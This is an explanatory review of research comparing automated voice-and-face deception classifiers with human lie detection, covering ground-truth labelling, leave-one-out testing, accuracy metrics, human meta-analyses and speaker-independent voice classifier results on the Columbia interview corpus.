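# Can automated classifiers detect deception from voice and face better than people can?

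## What is being compared, and how success is measured

Automated lie detection uses computer models to judge whether a person is lying. One branch analyses recordings of the voice and face. Software measures features such as the pitch of the voice or the strength of a smile, and a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples, sorts the recording into "lie" or "truth". Researchers discuss uses in border control, courts, job interviews and therapy. The appeal is that people are weak judges of honesty and often have to judge quickly. According to the review chapter *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, most officers at a congested border crossing have less than 20 seconds for a first assessment of a traveller.

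To claim that a classifier detects deception better than people do, researchers must define a lie, choose which people to compare it with, establish which statements were lies, and decide what counts as a good score.

### Deception and the people involved

Psychologists often follow Aldert Vrij in defining deception as a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, without warning them first. An honest mistake, such as a witness misremembering the colour of a car, is not deception because it isn't deliberate. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) explicitly excludes such mistakes.

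In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), nobody has deceived you unless you end up with a false belief, but a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Detection researchers need Vrij's looser usage of "deceive", because otherwise they would have to exclude every lie that a listener caught. The encyclopedia also discusses a story by Sartre in which a prisoner, meaning to mislead his guards, tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner has lied, though what he said was true. A lie detector therefore has to track what speakers believe, and fact-checking their words is not enough. People can also mislead with carefully chosen true sentences, but experiments on voice and face mostly study plain fabrication.

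The sender is the person who makes the true or false statements, and the receiver is the person they are talking to. Together they form a dyad. An observer judges the sender from a recording and takes no part in the conversation. Some datasets include recordings of both members of the dyad, and others only of the sender. Voice and face are two channels, which research papers call "modalities".

*Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment at Stockholm University, in which researchers filmed 22 pairs of strangers. In each pair, the sender completed seven sentences, one of them about a cherished memory, and the receiver asked follow-up questions for two minutes after each. Ten senders made up their answers and twelve told the truth. Afterwards, the receivers rated their partner's truthfulness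 on a 7-point scale. The researchers then compared the receivers with classifiers that had only the recordings.

### Why a lie might show

Reading lies from behaviour makes sense only if lying changes a person's state of mind and that change shows. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) focused on emotion. A sender who hides a feeling has to suppress its signs and usually fake those of another, and either effort can fail. They called the failure leakage if it reveals the hidden information, and a deception clue if it only suggests to the receiver that something is wrong, as with a smile that lasts too long.

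Ekman and Friesen expected some parts of the body to give away deception more than others. The face moves fast, can form many expressions and attracts the most comment, so people learn to control it. People pay little attention to legs and feet, including their own. They therefore do most of their nonverbal lying with the face, which is a problem for face-reading software. Ekman and Friesen made an exception for micro displays, expressions that convey emotion in slow-motion film but are so brief that untrained observers usually miss them. This is why they described the face as "equipped to lie the most and leak the most", and it explains much of the later interest in cameras that catch every frame. They limited the theory to encounters in which at least one person cares about the outcome, and excluded white lies and casual games.

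The main alternative to leakage is mental effort. Liars have to suppress the truth, invent a substitute, keep the story straight and guess what the listener is thinking, while watching their own behaviour. This strain might show as slow answers, speech errors, "um"s or a lack of gestures. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, pooled 21 response-time studies with 792 participants and found that people were consistently faster to tell the truth than to lie. However, response-time tasks differ greatly from open conversation, and *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2023) discusses the limits of seven justifications for the idea that lying is harder. Unrehearsed liars show more signs of strain. The Stockholm researchers asked all senders, honest and dishonest, to rehearse. This kept familiarity with the material from giving the liars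 away, but it probably removed some of the strain that a classifier could have detected.

Truth tellers can also experience fear and effort. An honest traveller may tense up when an official asks a hostile question, and someone telling a white lie may feel nothing. According to *Catching a Deceiver in the Act*, a study of interactive interviews, researchers have shifted towards looking for signs of effort partly because stress is common among truth tellers in most interviews. So a classifier for voice and face can at best detect a state that tends to accompany lying in the setting where the recordings were made.

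### Where the right answers come from

Both training and scoring need ground truth, an independent record of which statements were lies. The simplest way to get this record is to assign participants to lie or tell the truth. The Stockholm team randomly assigned pairs of participants to the honest or dishonest condition, so the liars did not select themselves. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that participants in the Miami University Deception Detection Database were instructed to talk about people they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely.

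Assigning senders to lie or tell the truth makes it clear what each was supposed to do, but it doesn't guarantee that every sentence complied. An instructed liar may borrow from real memories, and an honest sender may embellish. Assignment also makes the lying less realistic. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) reports the objection that lying at an experimenter's request may differ in kind from unsanctioned lying. A sender with permission to lie has little reason to feel guilty, and guilt is one of the things that Ekman and Friesen expected to leak.

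Other designs let people choose whether to lie. In the UR Lying Dataset, described in *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021), players answered questions about a picture and won $10 if their partner believed a truth and $20 if their partner believed a lie. In *Machine Learning-based Lie Detector applied to a Novel Annotated Game Dataset* (2021), players put cards face down and announced their number, so turning the cards over showed whether the announcement was true. Some mock-crime studies let participants decide whether to take money from an envelope before an interview. These designs can produce very reliable labels, and the liar has a motive. But people who choose to lie may be more confident or more practised than people who don't, so a classifier can end up detecting those traits instead of lies.

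Trials involve the high stakes that laboratory studies lack. The best-known collection of trial footage has 121 clips of about 28 seconds each. Its makers used verdicts, exonerations and police testimony to label the clips, treating a guilty verdict as a sign of deception and an acquittal or exoneration as a sign of truth. But a guilty defendant can say many true things in a clip, and courts sometimes convict innocent people. Fitzpatrick and Bachenko (2012) wrote in *Building a Data Collection for Deception Research* that a scarcity of verified ground truth in real-world data had held back research on high-stakes lies.

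Published accuracy depends partly on how researchers decide which statements are lies. The clearest evidence comes from work on written and transcribed statements, which uses the same labelling methods as work on voice and face. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports and found only 36 with labels that were both clear and fully verifiable. Another 110 relied on participants following instructions. In their analysis, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with instruction-based labels than with verifiable ones, and 5.2 points lower with labels inferred from plausible proxies such as court decisions.

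### Training, testing and leave-one-out

A classifier's data resemble a spreadsheet in which each row is an example, each column is a feature (a number that software has measured from the recording), and one further column holds the label. In Stockholm, free software extracted 25 facial features from every video frame and 24 acoustic features a hundred times a second. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. With so many numbers and only 22 conversations, some pattern will separate the liars from the truth tellers by chance. A model can fit that pattern perfectly, so its score on the training data is almost worthless as evidence that it can detect deception in new conversations.

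The remedy is to test on examples that played no part in training. Researchers with plenty of data put aside a fixed portion. Those with little often use leave-one-out cross-validation, which went as follows in Stockholm:

1. Remove one dyad from the 22.
2. Train a classifier on the other 21, with their labels.
3. Have it label the missing dyad, and note whether it was right.
4. Put the dyad back, remove the next one and train again from scratch.
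5. After 22 rounds, divide the number of correct verdicts by 22.

Every dyad serves as the test case exactly once. The 22 rounds produce 22 slightly different models, so the result measures the training method rather than any single model. Leaving out only a single clip makes the test easier if other clips of the same speaker stay in the training data. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) includes participant identifiers for its 41 text collections so that users can keep all of a person's texts in either the training data or the test data.

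In leave-one-out cross-validation, removing a test case slightly lowers the share of its own class, lie or truth, in the training data. This pushes a model that leans towards the training average slightly towards the wrong answer each time, while a rule that predicts the opposite of the average can appear skilled without using any recording. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) simulated random datasets of 250 to 300 cases and found that a dummy predictor still beat guessing even with 100 cases left out at a time.

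### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Recall for lies is the share of actual lies that the judge flags, and precision for lies is the share of flagged statements that really are lies. One can compute both for truths as well. F1 combines them in one number that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUC uses the judge's degree of suspicion instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

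Suppose a set of 100 statements contains 60 truths and 40 lies. Judge A calls every statement true. Judge B flags 40 statements as lies and is right on 20 of them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged (of 40) | 0 | 20 |
| Truths accepted (of 60) | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Recall for lies | 0% | 50% |
| Precision for lies | none flagged | 50% |
| F1 for lies | 0 | 0.50 |
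| F1 for truths | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Judge A has detected nothing and still scores 60%, ten points above a coin flip. The two judges have the same accuracy, and A even has the higher F1 for truths. "Chance level" can therefore mean either the 50% that coin-flipping gives on average or the score from always guessing the more common class, which equals that class's share of the statements. A useful judge has to beat both. Loconte and colleagues estimated that when nine statements in ten belong to one class, the average text classifier reaches 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% from always guessing that class.

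The Stockholm receivers judged much as Judge A did. They were right about 13 of 22 dyads (59%), while calling everyone honest would have been right about 12. They believed all twelve truthful senders and caught one of the ten liars. Their precision for lies was 1.00, but they made only one accusation. The sample is also so small that someone flipping a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in four.

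A judge's tendency to answer "honest" or "lying" is separate from their ability to tell lies from truths. Researchers must choose a cut-off to turn a 7-point rating into a verdict. A person with a truth bias, the habit of believing too readily, may tend to rate liars as less honest than truth-tellers but still put nearly everyone on the honest side of the cut-off. That person's AUC would be above chance, but their recall for lies would be close to zero.

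### What a fair contest requires

People and machines should judge the same recordings with the same information, and researchers should score them in the same way. The Stockholm comparison only partly meets this standard. Its receivers heard what the senders said and could ask about it, while the classifiers had acoustic and facial measurements but no words. Some classifiers also had data on the receiver's voice and face. The researchers tried 24 combinations of channels, participants and methods, so comparing the best of these with the receivers' single score favors the classifiers.

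The human judges' task can also be set up in different ways. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports deception researcher Tim Levine's complaint that most studies have judges wait passively for the liar to give something away, whereas real interrogators ask strategic questions. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, found that participants performed at chance level when free to use any cue, but consistently told lies from truths when instructed to judge only by how detailed a statement was.

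A classifier also gets the correct label for every training example, whereas human judges rarely get any feedback before the test. A fair comparison would first show people a series of cases from the same experiment, with the correct answers. In the Stockholm experiment, each receiver met one sender and saw no such cases beforehand, while the classifiers trained on 21 before each prediction.

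## How well people detect lies from voices and faces

Without special aids, people correctly judge whether a statement is a lie about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the meta-analysis that produced this figure, statistically pooled results from 206 published and unpublished documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 41 people each judged 16 messages from strangers. The messages lasted under a minute, usually half of them were lies, and the judges had to decide immediately.

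Among the 292 groups that classified statements as lies or truths, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%. The extreme scores came from small tests, and groups that made thousands of judgments scored close to the average. Researchers occasionally announce a detection rate of about 70% as a breakthrough, but Bond and DePaulo think luck is the most plausible explanation for such rates.

Accuracy differs more between truths and lies than between kinds of judge. People correctly identified 61.3% of truths but only 47.6% of lies. The table shows averages across studies, weighted by the precision of each result.

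| Judges | Correct verdicts | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Saw silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Heard audio only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Saw and heard the sender | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Receivers | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Observers of a conversation | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Non-experts | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Experts | 54.5% | 52.3% |

People who watched silent video were barely better than chance at detecting lies. In experiments that compared formats directly, they did worse with silent video than with a written transcript, and about equally well with transcripts, audio and video with sound. Audio carries words as well as tone of voice, so most of what people pick up may come from the words, although few experiments included transcripts. Judges who saw only a face rated truths and lies almost identically, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations. The nine groups who saw only a body did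 no better, although Ekman and Friesen had expected the body to reveal more than the face.

The experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Their small lead over non-experts in the table disappears in the 19 studies where both groups judged the same messages. Experts were more sceptical than non-experts. People's confidence is almost unrelated to their accuracy. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites a correlation of 0.04 between the two.

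Receivers, who judge the person they are talking to, matter most for a comparison with classifiers, but the evidence on them is limited. It covers 18 groups of receivers, compared with 189 groups of observers, who watched someone else's conversation. Observers scored about two points higher on average, but they mostly judged different senders than the receivers did. In studies that included both, receivers and observers did about equally well. Receivers were more trusting in both kinds of comparison.

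Critics often object that laboratory liars have nothing to lose. Experiments that varied motivation directly found motivated lies slightly easier to detect, but across the whole literature motivation made no reliable difference to accuracy. In Bond and DePaulo's data, senders with a reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges believed 54.4% of unmotivated senders and 46.8% of motivated ones. An anxious but truthful traveler at a border therefore has some reason to worry that human judges won't believe them.

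### Truth bias and the ability to discriminate

Levine measures truth bias as the share of all messages that a person judges honest. In Bond and DePaulo's studies, people judged about 56% of messages honest on average, although usually only half were true. The Stockholm receivers, who believed 21 of 22 senders, were an extreme case.

According to Levine's truth-default theory, the bias arises because people normally take honesty for granted, without weighing up each statement, unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a clash with known facts. Since most people are honest most of the time, this habit works well in daily life, though it fails when someone lies.

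Bond and DePaulo offer a different explanation. People think of liars as tormented by guilt and seldom meet anyone who matches that image. They are also reluctant to call someone a liar, especially someone they have just been talking to. Receivers' high level of trust is consistent with both this account and Levine's. Experiments may understate the effect because they ask people whether a statement is a lie, which people might never consider in ordinary conversation.

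It would be natural to blame truth bias for the poor accuracy, but it explains very little of it. Signal detection theory offers a measure of skill that doesn't depend on where a judge sets the cut-off. Called d′ ("d-prime"), it is the distance between the average impressions of honesty that truths and lies make, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of truths judged true) − z(share of lies judged true)

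Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. People judged 61.3% of truths and 52.4% of lies to be true, so d′ is 0.29 − 0.06 = 0.23. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each group separately and got an average of 0.24. Judges with a d′ of 0.24 would be right 54.8% of the time if they used the ideal cut-off. They were actually right 54.5% of the time, so removing the bias would add only about 0.3 percentage points. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 0.24 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, which is a fairer number to compare with a classifier's.

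Bias affects accuracy when truths and lies are unevenly mixed. If judges kept the same hit rates, they would be right about 60% of the time when nine statements in ten were true and about 49% of the time when nine in ten were lies, even though their skill would be the same. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind, because experimenters almost always use an even mix of truths and lies.

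Making people more suspicious does not solve the problem. Across studies, groups that caught more lies also rejected more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two accuracy rates. Curci and colleagues found a similar pattern when 50 Italian volunteers each watched 10 videotaped interviews. Higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy when the interviewee was honest and lower accuracy when the interviewee was lying, which would be expected if confident judges were mostly those who believed the interviewees.

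### LieCatcher

Bond and DePaulo's averages combine many kinds of message. In *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020) studied one kind, answers to interview questions, using an online game called LieCatcher. The recordings came from the Columbia X-Cultural Corpus, in which 340 native speakers of English or Mandarin interviewed one another in English. Each person answered 24 biographical questions, such as "What is your father's job?", and lied on a random half chosen by the researchers. Interviewees earned money for lies that were believed, and interviewers earned money for detecting lies.

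The 431 raters were online workers who had spoken English fluently since the age of five or earlier. In each round they read a question, listened to the sender's first answer and chose "Truth" or "Lie". They couldn't choose until the recording had finished, and one item checked that they were listening by telling them which button to press. Each game had 13 questions, with truths and lies in equal numbers, and raters saw their score only at the end. Three people judged each of 5,340 answers.

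On average, the raters were right 49.93% of the time. When all three raters agreed, they were right 50.75% of the time, so pooling opinions didn't help. The interviewers in the original conversations, who could ask follow-up questions, were right 56.75% of the time.

The raters barely agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.135. Agreement was even lower for answers of 30 words or more, although longer answers should have given the raters more evidence. When raters did agree, they more often believed the answer than doubted it. All three believed 33% of the answers, and at least two believed 70%. They also believed native English speakers more often (73.5% of answers) than native Mandarin speakers (66.6%), although the researchers had balanced the recordings by native language.

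Chen and colleagues then tested which features of the answers were associated with trust and which with actual lying. Raters trusted people who spoke fast and loudly, but neither speaking rate nor average loudness distinguished lies from truths. Raters also trusted high-pitched voices, although the highest pitch peaks occurred in lies. They correctly distrusted "um"s and hedges such as "sort of", since liars used more of both.

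Among the speech-fluency measures, slow starts were most strongly linked to raters' distrust, but they didn't predict lying. The researchers timed a liar's delay from the end of the interviewer's question, while the raters' clips left out that silence. Raters could hear only a hesitation inside the clip, such as an opening "um", so the experiment can't show that they misread the pause before an answer. The senders had also supplied their false answers before the interviews, which may have helped them respond faster. Curci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt in which liars took longer to respond.

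Of the 11 features of voice and delivery associated with distrust, only three were valid signs of lying. Of all 31 features, including wording, 20 were valid. People seem to be worse at reading tone of voice than language.

After the game, nearly half the raters said they had listened to tone of voice, and about three in ten mentioned delays. No method was associated with higher accuracy, and people who judged by how confident the speaker sounded did almost three points worse than average. Taking longer over a decision made raters less trusting but no more accurate. Raters who had held jobs related to lie detection also took longer and were no more accurate than the rest.

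### Wrong cues or weak cues

People may get results like these because they look for the wrong cues, or because voices and faces reveal very little about lying. The difference matters for automation because software can easily ignore a false stereotype but can't recover information that a recording doesn't contain.

Survey results support the first explanation. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51 of them. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, of 158 possible cues in 120 studies, found no link between avoiding eye contact and lying. Fidgeting and blushing didn't indicate lying either. Liars had slightly higher voices and more dilated pupils, and their stories were less detailed and a little less plausible, but most cues had little or no connection with lying. Verschuere and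 colleagues cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations for 88 of the cues, meaning the behaviour of liars and truth tellers overlaps by 96%.

However, people may not be swayed by the cues they say they look for. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, pooled 153 samples of senders to see which behaviours went with being judged a liar. Eye contact had only a weak effect. People distrusted senders who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories were implausible. Compared with DePaulo's results, the cues that people relied on resembled the real ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.59 across 57 cues. But cues were much more weakly related to lying, with an average correlation of 0.09, than to being judged a liar, with an average of 0.25.

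Hartwig and Bond then divided human accuracy into parts, using a method called the lens model. It involves two statistical predictions from the same set of behaviours, one of who is lying and one of whom the judges will call a liar. Accuracy, expressed as the correlation between verdicts and reality, is approximately the product of three numbers:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of the verdicts × match between the two predictions

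0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 means judges give the cues roughly the right relative weights. Perfect weights would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also applied the cues with perfect consistency, accuracy would reach 0.36, the maximum these cues allow. In studies of other kinds of judgment, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, cues predict the right answer better, with an average of 0.80 instead of 0.36. With cues that good, the same judges would score about 0.47.

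This is strong evidence that the cues to deception are weak, but it has two limitations. Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure the match within individual studies, so they calculated it from the other three numbers by assuming that the errors in the two predictions were unrelated. If those errors are related as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. People could then gain more from better judgment, though still not much. The 0.36 also applies only to behaviours that researchers had thought to code, often by hand, so software might measure something useful that no one had coded.

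LieCatcher partly supports both explanations. The raters did misread tone of voice. But classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained on the answers predicted which ones people would trust (F1 of 66.1%) much better than which ones were lies (55.5%). The comparison favors the first classifier, because it only had to sort answers on which all three raters agreed, and the researchers hadn't tuned the second. Even so, the second classifier performed poorly on the same material as the raters, without relying on stereotypes about liars.

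The published cues may be weaker than they look. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated how cue research accumulates. A small study of a weak cue will reach statistical significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect. If journals prefer significant results, they will tend to publish the exaggerated estimates. Luke concluded that small samples, publication bias and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many reported effects. Levine goes further and calls cue research a "poster child" for the replication crisis, the discovery that many social science findings don't hold up when researchers repeat the work.

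Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language could together identify deceptive public appeals with 90% accuracy. But the same signs didn't work when ten Brinke recently tried them on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

The best argument that observers are missing something comes from *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), which pooled 144 samples in which researchers had combined several cues statistically. The formulas identified lies with nearly 70% accuracy. This held for students and non-students, and for high and low stakes, which counts against the view that lies become much more visible when the liar has something to lose. The analysis left out machine learning, and its cues included the content of speech and general impressions such as nervousness,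 so 70% is not an estimate for voice and face alone. If Luke is right about inflated effects, the figure is probably too high. Still, the gap between 54% and 70% is the main reason to think a good classifier could beat an unaided person.

### When people do better

People can detect lies much better when they focus on how detailed or checkable a statement is. In two of the nine use-the-best studies, Verschuere and colleagues gave 338 people written alibis, some true and some false. Those who judged honesty directly gave truths and lies nearly the same ratings, even though they could earn money for accuracy. Others rated only how detailed each alibi was, or how much of it someone could check. When a cut-off from one study was used to classify the statements in the other, these ratings were right 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% for direct judgments.

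The researchers also tried the rule in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored their accounts for detail from 0 to 10, and judged an account truthful if it scored six or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. The study was small and exploratory and had no comparison group, but the interviewers made their decisions on the spot, and their accuracy was far higher than the 52% in Bond and DePaulo's table.

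Which cue people use matters as much as how simple the rule is. Participants who judged videos only by how much the speaker looked away could barely separate lies from truths. Detail was a better cue, but adding other cues to it lowered accuracy. In the last two studies, accuracy was 59% and 66% with detail alone, and 54% and 59% with several cues including detail.

Detail can be a sign of truth or of lying, depending on the question. The liars in the Columbia recordings gave longer, more specific and more concrete answers than the truth tellers, so a rater who took detail as a sign of truth would have done badly in LieCatcher. An honest person can describe an actual afternoon at length but may have little to say about a father's job, while a liar may feel a need to say more to make the job convincing. A person or machine needs to know that the rule "detailed means true" suits the kind of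 question before using it.

Curci and colleagues report that, in a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues, training in verbal cues had a medium effect on how accurately people identified lies, while training in vocal delivery and other nonverbal behaviour had almost no effect. The United States spent $900 million on a programme that taught airport staff to watch for 92 cues. Verschuere and colleagues judge that training people to watch for many cues has had limited success.

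Questions can also create differences between liars and honest people. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) describes a method for interviewing people who may be hiding their real views. The interviewer asks for the person's opinion, then asks them to play devil's advocate and argue the opposite. An honest person gives their real view in the first answer, while a liar gives theirs in the second. People usually have more to say for a view they hold, so the interviewer can compare how much the person says in each answer.

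Facts from outside the conversation may help most. Anderson (2015), in *Putting the detective work in lie detection*, reports Levine's advice to judge what people say against what one can realistically know, and to do some homework, which the internet has made easy. People also catch lies this way in ordinary life. When researchers asked them to recall a lie they had discovered, they rarely said the liar's behaviour had given it away. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

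These methods all rely on what people say, not on their voices or faces. The alibi judges had only text, the devil's advocate method compares arguments, and a fact-checker can work without meeting the person. A classifier that works from pitch and facial movement has none of this information. Neither does someone watching a silent video, so a classifier outperforms that person if its accuracy is above 50.5%. An interviewer who can choose the questions, listen to the answers and check them afterwards has a different task, and the 54% average is weak evidence of how well they could do it.

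## Classifiers that use the voice

A voice-only classifier analyzes how a person speaks and ignores the words. It starts with a digital recording, which is a long list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. In most studies, software first reduces these readings to a much shorter list of features.

### From recording to verdict

The software cuts the sound into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long. The voice changes so little within a frame that the software can treat it as a steady sound. Two free programs, Praat and openSMILE, do most of this work in deception research. They measure:

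- **Pitch:** how many times per second the vocal folds vibrate.
- **Loudness:** the strength of the sound wave, which researchers call intensity or energy.
- **Voice quality:** jitter is unevenness in the timing of successive vibrations, and shimmer is unevenness in their strength. A third measure compares the noise in a voice, as in hoarseness, with its regular tone.
- **Spectral features:** how the sound's energy spreads across low and high frequencies. The usual ones, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients or MFCCs, are a dozen or so numbers that describe this spread on a scale modelled on human hearing.

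A ten-second answer produces about a thousand frames, and a longer answer produces more. Most classifiers need the same number of inputs every time, so the software has to summarise. Levitan (2019), in *Deception in Spoken Dialogue*, used a standard openSMILE feature set from a 2009 emotion-recognition competition, on the reasoning that emotion and deception are related. It follows 16 measurements through the answer, along with how fast each one is changing. It then describes each of these 32 curves with 12 statistics, such as the mean, the range, the position of the highest point and the overall slope:

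(16 + 16) × 12 = 384 features

A three-word reply and a two-minute story each become one row of 384 numbers, which omits most of the information about what happened when.

These numbers reveal a lot about who is speaking. In Levitan's recordings, a single feature, the amount by which pitch varied, was enough to identify a speaker's gender 93% of the time. To stop such differences from swamping any trace of lying, researchers often rescale each feature by speaker:

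z = (value − speaker's average) / speaker's standard deviation

If the pitch of someone's answers usually peaks at 250 vibrations per second, with a standard deviation of 20, an answer that peaks at 280 scores 1.5. The score measures how far the answer departs from that person's usual peak. But rescaling requires a good sample of the person's speech. Levitan had a whole interview with each speaker, while a border officer may have only 20 seconds of speech to work with.

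The last step is classification. One common method, the random forest, builds many decision trees (Levitan's forests had 100), each a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether the maximum loudness exceeds some value. Each tree uses random parts of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and the majority result becomes the forest's classification.

### The Columbia interviews

The best-known comparison of voice classifiers with people uses the Columbia X-Cultural Corpus, which is also the source of the answers in LieCatcher. The corpus contains 122 hours of speech from 340 people, while the largest earlier collection of cleanly recorded deceptive speech had about seven hours from 32 speakers.

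Two strangers sat in a soundproof booth with a curtain between them, so the interviewer could hear the interviewee but not see them. The interviewer could ask the 24 questions in any order. The interviewer gained $1 for each correct judgment and lost $1 for each mistake, while the interviewee gained $1 for each lie the interviewer believed and lost $1 for each lie the interviewer caught. Then the two swapped roles.

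Participants had prepared their false answers on questionnaires, so the researchers knew which answers were lies. But liars could still say true things in support of a false answer. In Levitan's example, an interviewee falsely says that her mother is a doctor, then truthfully adds that her mother worked late and that she felt neglected as a child. Interviewees therefore also pressed a T or F key as they spoke, to label each phrase as true or false.

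*Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) compared eight voice measures in true and false answers. Maximum pitch and loudness were higher in the false answers. Average pitch and loudness, speaking rate, and the three measures of voice quality did not differ reliably.

Even the two positive results were small. The published test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.10 standard deviations for maximum pitch and 0.08 for maximum loudness. A judge who relied on either measure alone would be right about 52% of the time. Strain may not fully explain these differences. False answers in this corpus tended to be longer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one high or loud moment. That would raise the maximum without changing the average, which is the pattern the researchers found.

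The two signs also varied by group, and neither appeared in all of them. Maximum pitch rose reliably in the lies of men and native Mandarin speakers, but not in those of women or native English speakers. Maximum loudness rose reliably among men and native English speakers, but not among native Mandarin speakers. Among women, the rise in loudness fell just short of significance. Only the Mandarin speakers, who were using a second language, spoke more slowly when lying. Splitting the data leaves fewer answers in each group, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a rule such as "liars raise their voices" would work poorly for many of these speakers.

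The researchers then trained classifiers on 7,878 question segments, half of them true and half false, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their best model for all speakers was a random forest that used the 384 openSMILE features plus the speaker's gender and native language. It was right 75.21% of the time based on the first answer to each question, with an F1 of 72.77. It flagged about two thirds of the lies, and 79% of the answers it flagged were lies. It appeared to do much better than the interviewers, who were right 56.75% of the time. Levitan and colleagues called voice features "highly effective" for the task.

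### Testing the same method on new speakers

Levitan and colleagues don't mention keeping each speaker's answers together when they describe how they split the data into training and test sets. Each person answered up to 24 questions, so a random split would put almost every test speaker in the training data too. The classifier could then learn how particular people sound when they lie, which wouldn't help it judge a stranger.

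A year later, Levitan ran a speaker-independent test on the same corpus. She divided the speakers into ten groups and tested each group with a classifier trained only on the other nine. A random forest with the same 384 features was right on 54.84% of first answers, almost 20 percentage points below the 2018 result for those features. It was right on 56.15% of whole exchanges, which include replies to follow-up questions.

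The table shows her best results when she combined several sets of features. Guessing would score 50%.

| Material | Voice features | Words and grammar | Interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases between pauses | 52.9% | 56.0% | – |
| Single turns | 53.0% | 57.9% | – |
| First answers | 56.4% | 65.8% | – |
| Whole exchanges | 58.1% | 69.8% | 56.75% |

Only the last row allows a direct comparison with people, because interviewers gave their verdicts after the follow-up questions. In that row, the voice classifier scored 1.35 points higher than the interviewers. By a rough calculation that treats the exchanges as independent, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in twelve if the two were equally good. Levitan also reported the best of four kinds of classifier, which slightly favors the classifier. On this evidence, voice classifiers and interviewers performed about equally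 well with unfamiliar speakers, although the interviewers had the advantage of hearing the words.

An obvious possible explanation for the drop from 75% is that the earlier training and test data shared speakers, and Levitan tested this. On whole exchanges, a neural network using openSMILE features had an F1 of 56.93 when the training and test speakers were different and 70.93 when they overlapped. But overlap made no significant difference to random forests or her other standard classifiers. The 2018 model was a random forest, so overlap alone doesn't explain its score, and it isn't clear from the published descriptions what does. The lower figures are still the better guide to how the method would work on a stranger, since Levitan states that no speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

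The same caution applies to other high scores on this corpus. In *Hybrid Acoustic-Lexical Deep Learning Approach for Deception Detection*, Mendels, Levitan and colleagues (2017) classified phrases that typically lasted about a second. Their neural network reached an F1 of 62.71 from the voice alone, but they don't say whether they separated speakers. When Levitan later trained a network of the same design on phrases, it scored 60.49 when speakers were mixed and 52.51 when they were separated. The 2017 result looks much more like the mixed-speaker result.

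An, Levitan and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Personality Recognition For Deception Detection*, reached an F1 of about 74 with a network that used voice and words and also learned to predict the speaker's personality. They reported how many samples they used for training and testing, but not whether any speakers appeared in both sets. Their samples included both short phrases and the longer turns containing them, so a random split could have put the same speech in both the training and test sets. Learning to predict personality could also have helped the network recognise individual speakers. An and colleagues suggest that the extra task led the network to rely on more useful features, but their results can't show which of these explanations is correct.

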